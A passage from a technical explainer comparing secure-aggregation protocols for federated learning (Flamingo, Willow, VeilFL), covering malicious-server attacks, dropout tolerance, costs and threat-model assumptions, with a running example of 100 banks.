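4. The server labels each client online or offline. The decryptors sign the list of labels they received and exchange signatures. They continue only if more than two thirds of them signed the same list.
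5. The decryptors help the server recover the individual masks of online clients and the shared masks of offline ones. The server removes these masks and gets the sum.

In Flamingo, the seed determines which clients act as decryptors. *OPA* instead describes them as chosen by the server, which would be a serious weakness because the server could choose accomplices.

#### Why the server can't get both masks

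A malicious server might send decryptors conflicting lists, some showing bank C as online and others showing it as offline. Suppose there are 61 decryptors, at most 20 of them corrupted. Each list needs 41 signatures, so two different lists need 82. At least 21 decryptors would have to sign both, and at least one of them would be honest. Honest decryptors sign only one list per round, so the attack fails. The 20 corrupted decryptors also can't recover a mask by themselves, because that takes 21.

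The server could also ask for one kind of mask now and the other in a later round. To prevent this, clients attach the round number to their encrypted codes, and decryptors ignore codes from other rounds. Decryptors also refuse to help if the server labels too many clients as offline. Otherwise, the server could label 99 banks as offline and learn the update of the remaining one.

#### Tolerance and cost

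Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the server and a fixed share of the clients, chosen before the protocol starts. If η is the corrupted share of decryptors and δ is the largest share that drops out in any one phase, their condition is

2δ + η < 1/3

The dropout share counts twice because some decryptors may miss the setup and others may miss the current round. If 60 of the 100 banks were decryptors, including all ten corrupted banks, η would be 1/6. The system could then tolerate losing four honest decryptors during setup and another four in a round, but not five each time.

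A new group of clients can take over as decryptors every few rounds to spread the work. The old decryptors give them new shares of the same secret key. These can't be combined with the old shares, so an attacker can't pool the shares it held before and after the change.

In simulated rounds with 1,000 clients, 60 decryptors and updates of about 16,000 numbers, an ordinary client needed 0.22 seconds of computing time and a decryptor another 0.66 seconds. Flamingo's server needed about 2.5 seconds, compared with 1.4 for BBGLR's. Flamingo was still about three times as fast overall, because it needs three exchanges of messages per round instead of six, and only the first involves all the clients. Training a model to recognise handwritten digits took about 40 minutes instead of 3.5 hours. Ma and colleagues also compared training with and without protection for two image models. Protection made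 training take 1.4 and 1.7 times as long, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

#### Willow: adding the keys instead

Flamingo needs a list of all the clients before training starts. Willow lets clients join at any time and send a single message without waiting for others. Each client encrypts its update with its own key, then encrypts that key so that only the decryptors can open it. The server can add the encrypted updates together, and separately the encrypted keys. Suppose bank A adds a key of 40 to its update of 5 and sends 45, and bank B adds a key of 13 to its update of 2 and sends 15. The server adds these to get 60. It also adds the two encrypted keys, and the decryptors open only their sum, 53. The server subtracts 53 from 60 to get 7, the sum of the two updates.

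If a client drops out, the server excludes it from both sums, so none of its masks are left over. The keys are much shorter than the updates, so the decryptors' work doesn't grow with the size of the model. For updates of 100,000 numbers, each client uploads less than 500 KB and adds about 0.4 seconds to the server's computing time.

A malicious server could ask the decryptors to open a single bank's key instead of the sum. Willow therefore adds *verifiers*, who check that the sum includes each contribution at most once and count how many there are. A corrupted client could also expose a bank's key by sending the negative of the other banks' encrypted keys, which would cancel those keys and leave only the target's. To prevent this, each client must prove that it knows the key it encrypted. Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *WillowFold* that these proofs need a stronger security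 property than the original analysis required.

Willow tolerates any number of corrupted clients, provided that more than half of the decryptors and more than half of the verifiers are honest. The verifiers' total work grows in proportion to the number of clients. Hafezi and colleagues reduce this work enough for a committee to check a sum from eight million clients in under a second.

In *OPA* (One-shot Private Aggregation, 2024), even the committee members send only one message per round. *DisAgg* (2026) gives its committee a larger role by having a small group of clients do the aggregation itself.

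### What the single server can still do

Key-holders control what the server can read but not what it sends out, so in both Flamingo and Willow the server can get the correct sum and then publish a false model. Both systems would need an additional check like those described earlier for a single server. Neither system prevents poisoning, although Bell-Clark and colleagues expect that Willow could use ACORN's size checks. In the basic version of Flamingo, a single malicious client can also ruin the sum by using the wrong masks.

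The server also supplies the model that clients train, so it can add a layer designed to leak records through the sum, as Fowl and colleagues showed. *FOVA* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 attack that reconstructs data from aggregated gradients. Flamingo's shared masks can include Pasquini and colleagues' check against sending different models to different clients. Willow has no shared masks, so it would need another check.

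The protocols differ more in how much control the server has over participation. Flamingo's seed determines who takes part, but the server can exclude honest clients by labelling them offline, up to the permitted dropout rate. If that rate is 5% and 10% of the banks are corrupted, the sum must include at least 85 honest banks. In Willow, a malicious server can exclude any honest client. It can also surround a target with Sybils, because Willow doesn't check clients' identities. The verifiers can count contributions but can't tell which are fake. Bell-Clark and colleagues suggest differential privacy to limit what such an attack reveals.

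### VeilFL: separate committees for tracing and naming

VeilFL, by Mishra and colleagues, divides power over clients' identities as well as their updates. Registered clients take part anonymously, but the system can identify those that repeatedly break the rules. Two aggregators each receive a share of every update and use PINE, an existing method, to check that the update's norm isn't too large without seeing the update itself.

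Each client uses a secret number to create a different pseudonym for each round, so two submissions in the same round carry the same pseudonym. Each submission also contains an encrypted *tracing handle*, which is the same in every round. A public log records a fault if a client submits twice in one round or if both aggregators sign a statement that its update failed the length check. The *tracing committee* then decrypts the handle, which links the fault to earlier ones by the same client without revealing who the client is. After a set number of linked faults, a separate *identification committee* converts the handle into the client's entry in the register.

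For example, let the handle be 2ᵘ and the identification committee's secret be 3, with all arithmetic modulo 101. A client with u = 7 has the handle 2⁷ = 128, which reduces to 27. When it registered, it raised the committee's public key, 2³ = 8, to the power 7 to get its register entry, 89. The committee can get the same entry by raising the handle to the power of its secret, because 27³ is also 89. With realistically large numbers, nobody else could make this conversion. In practice, the members of each committee hold only shares of its secret.

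These steps add little work. Creating a submission takes about 2 milliseconds, checking one takes 3 milliseconds, and each committee's step takes less than 4.3 milliseconds. The measurements exclude PINE itself, training, and network delays.

#### Reading the threat model

Mishra and colleagues state what they assume about each party, which makes it possible to ask what would happen if an assumption failed:

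| Party | Assumption | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | any number may be malicious | already covered |
| Aggregators | follow the protocol and don't collude, but may be curious | they could read updates together or frame honest clients |
| Issuer of credentials | follows the rules, but may be curious | it could give an attacker extra identities |
| Tracing committee | too few corrupted members to decrypt a handle | it could link a client's honest submissions across rounds |
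| Identification committee | too few corrupted members to convert a handle | it could help name a client after a single fault |
| Public log | permanent, available and the same for everyone | committees could act on false records |
| Network | may delay, repeat or drop messages | already covered, but anonymity needs a channel that hides the sender |

The attacker must choose which committee members to corrupt in advance, and nobody may sit on both committees. Mishra and colleagues exclude malicious or colluding aggregators, a malicious issuer or log, and captured committees from their threat model. They also exclude Sybil registration, clients that share their credentials, and harmful updates that pass the length check.

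The guarantee in the first row is therefore weaker than it seems. All ten corrupted banks could send poisoned updates of normal length in every round without committing a fault, so neither committee would act against them.

The assumption about the aggregators matters most because the log can't repeat the length check and relies on their signatures. One dishonest aggregator could probably make an honest bank's update fail by misreporting its half of the check, and the other would then sign the rejection in good faith. VeilFL would therefore work better with two trusted outside organisations as aggregators than with two banks drawn by lot. Its anonymity would also be of limited use to 100 banks that all take part in every round, since everyone already knows who is participating.

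The required number of faults also depends on the committee members' honesty. The identification committee's calculation works after one fault as well as after ten, and only honest members' refusal to take part prevents early identification. The banks could try to limit the risk of capture by regularly drawing new committees, as they might for aggregation, but in VeilFL, changing either committee starts a new fault history, so repeat offenders' earlier faults would no longer count.
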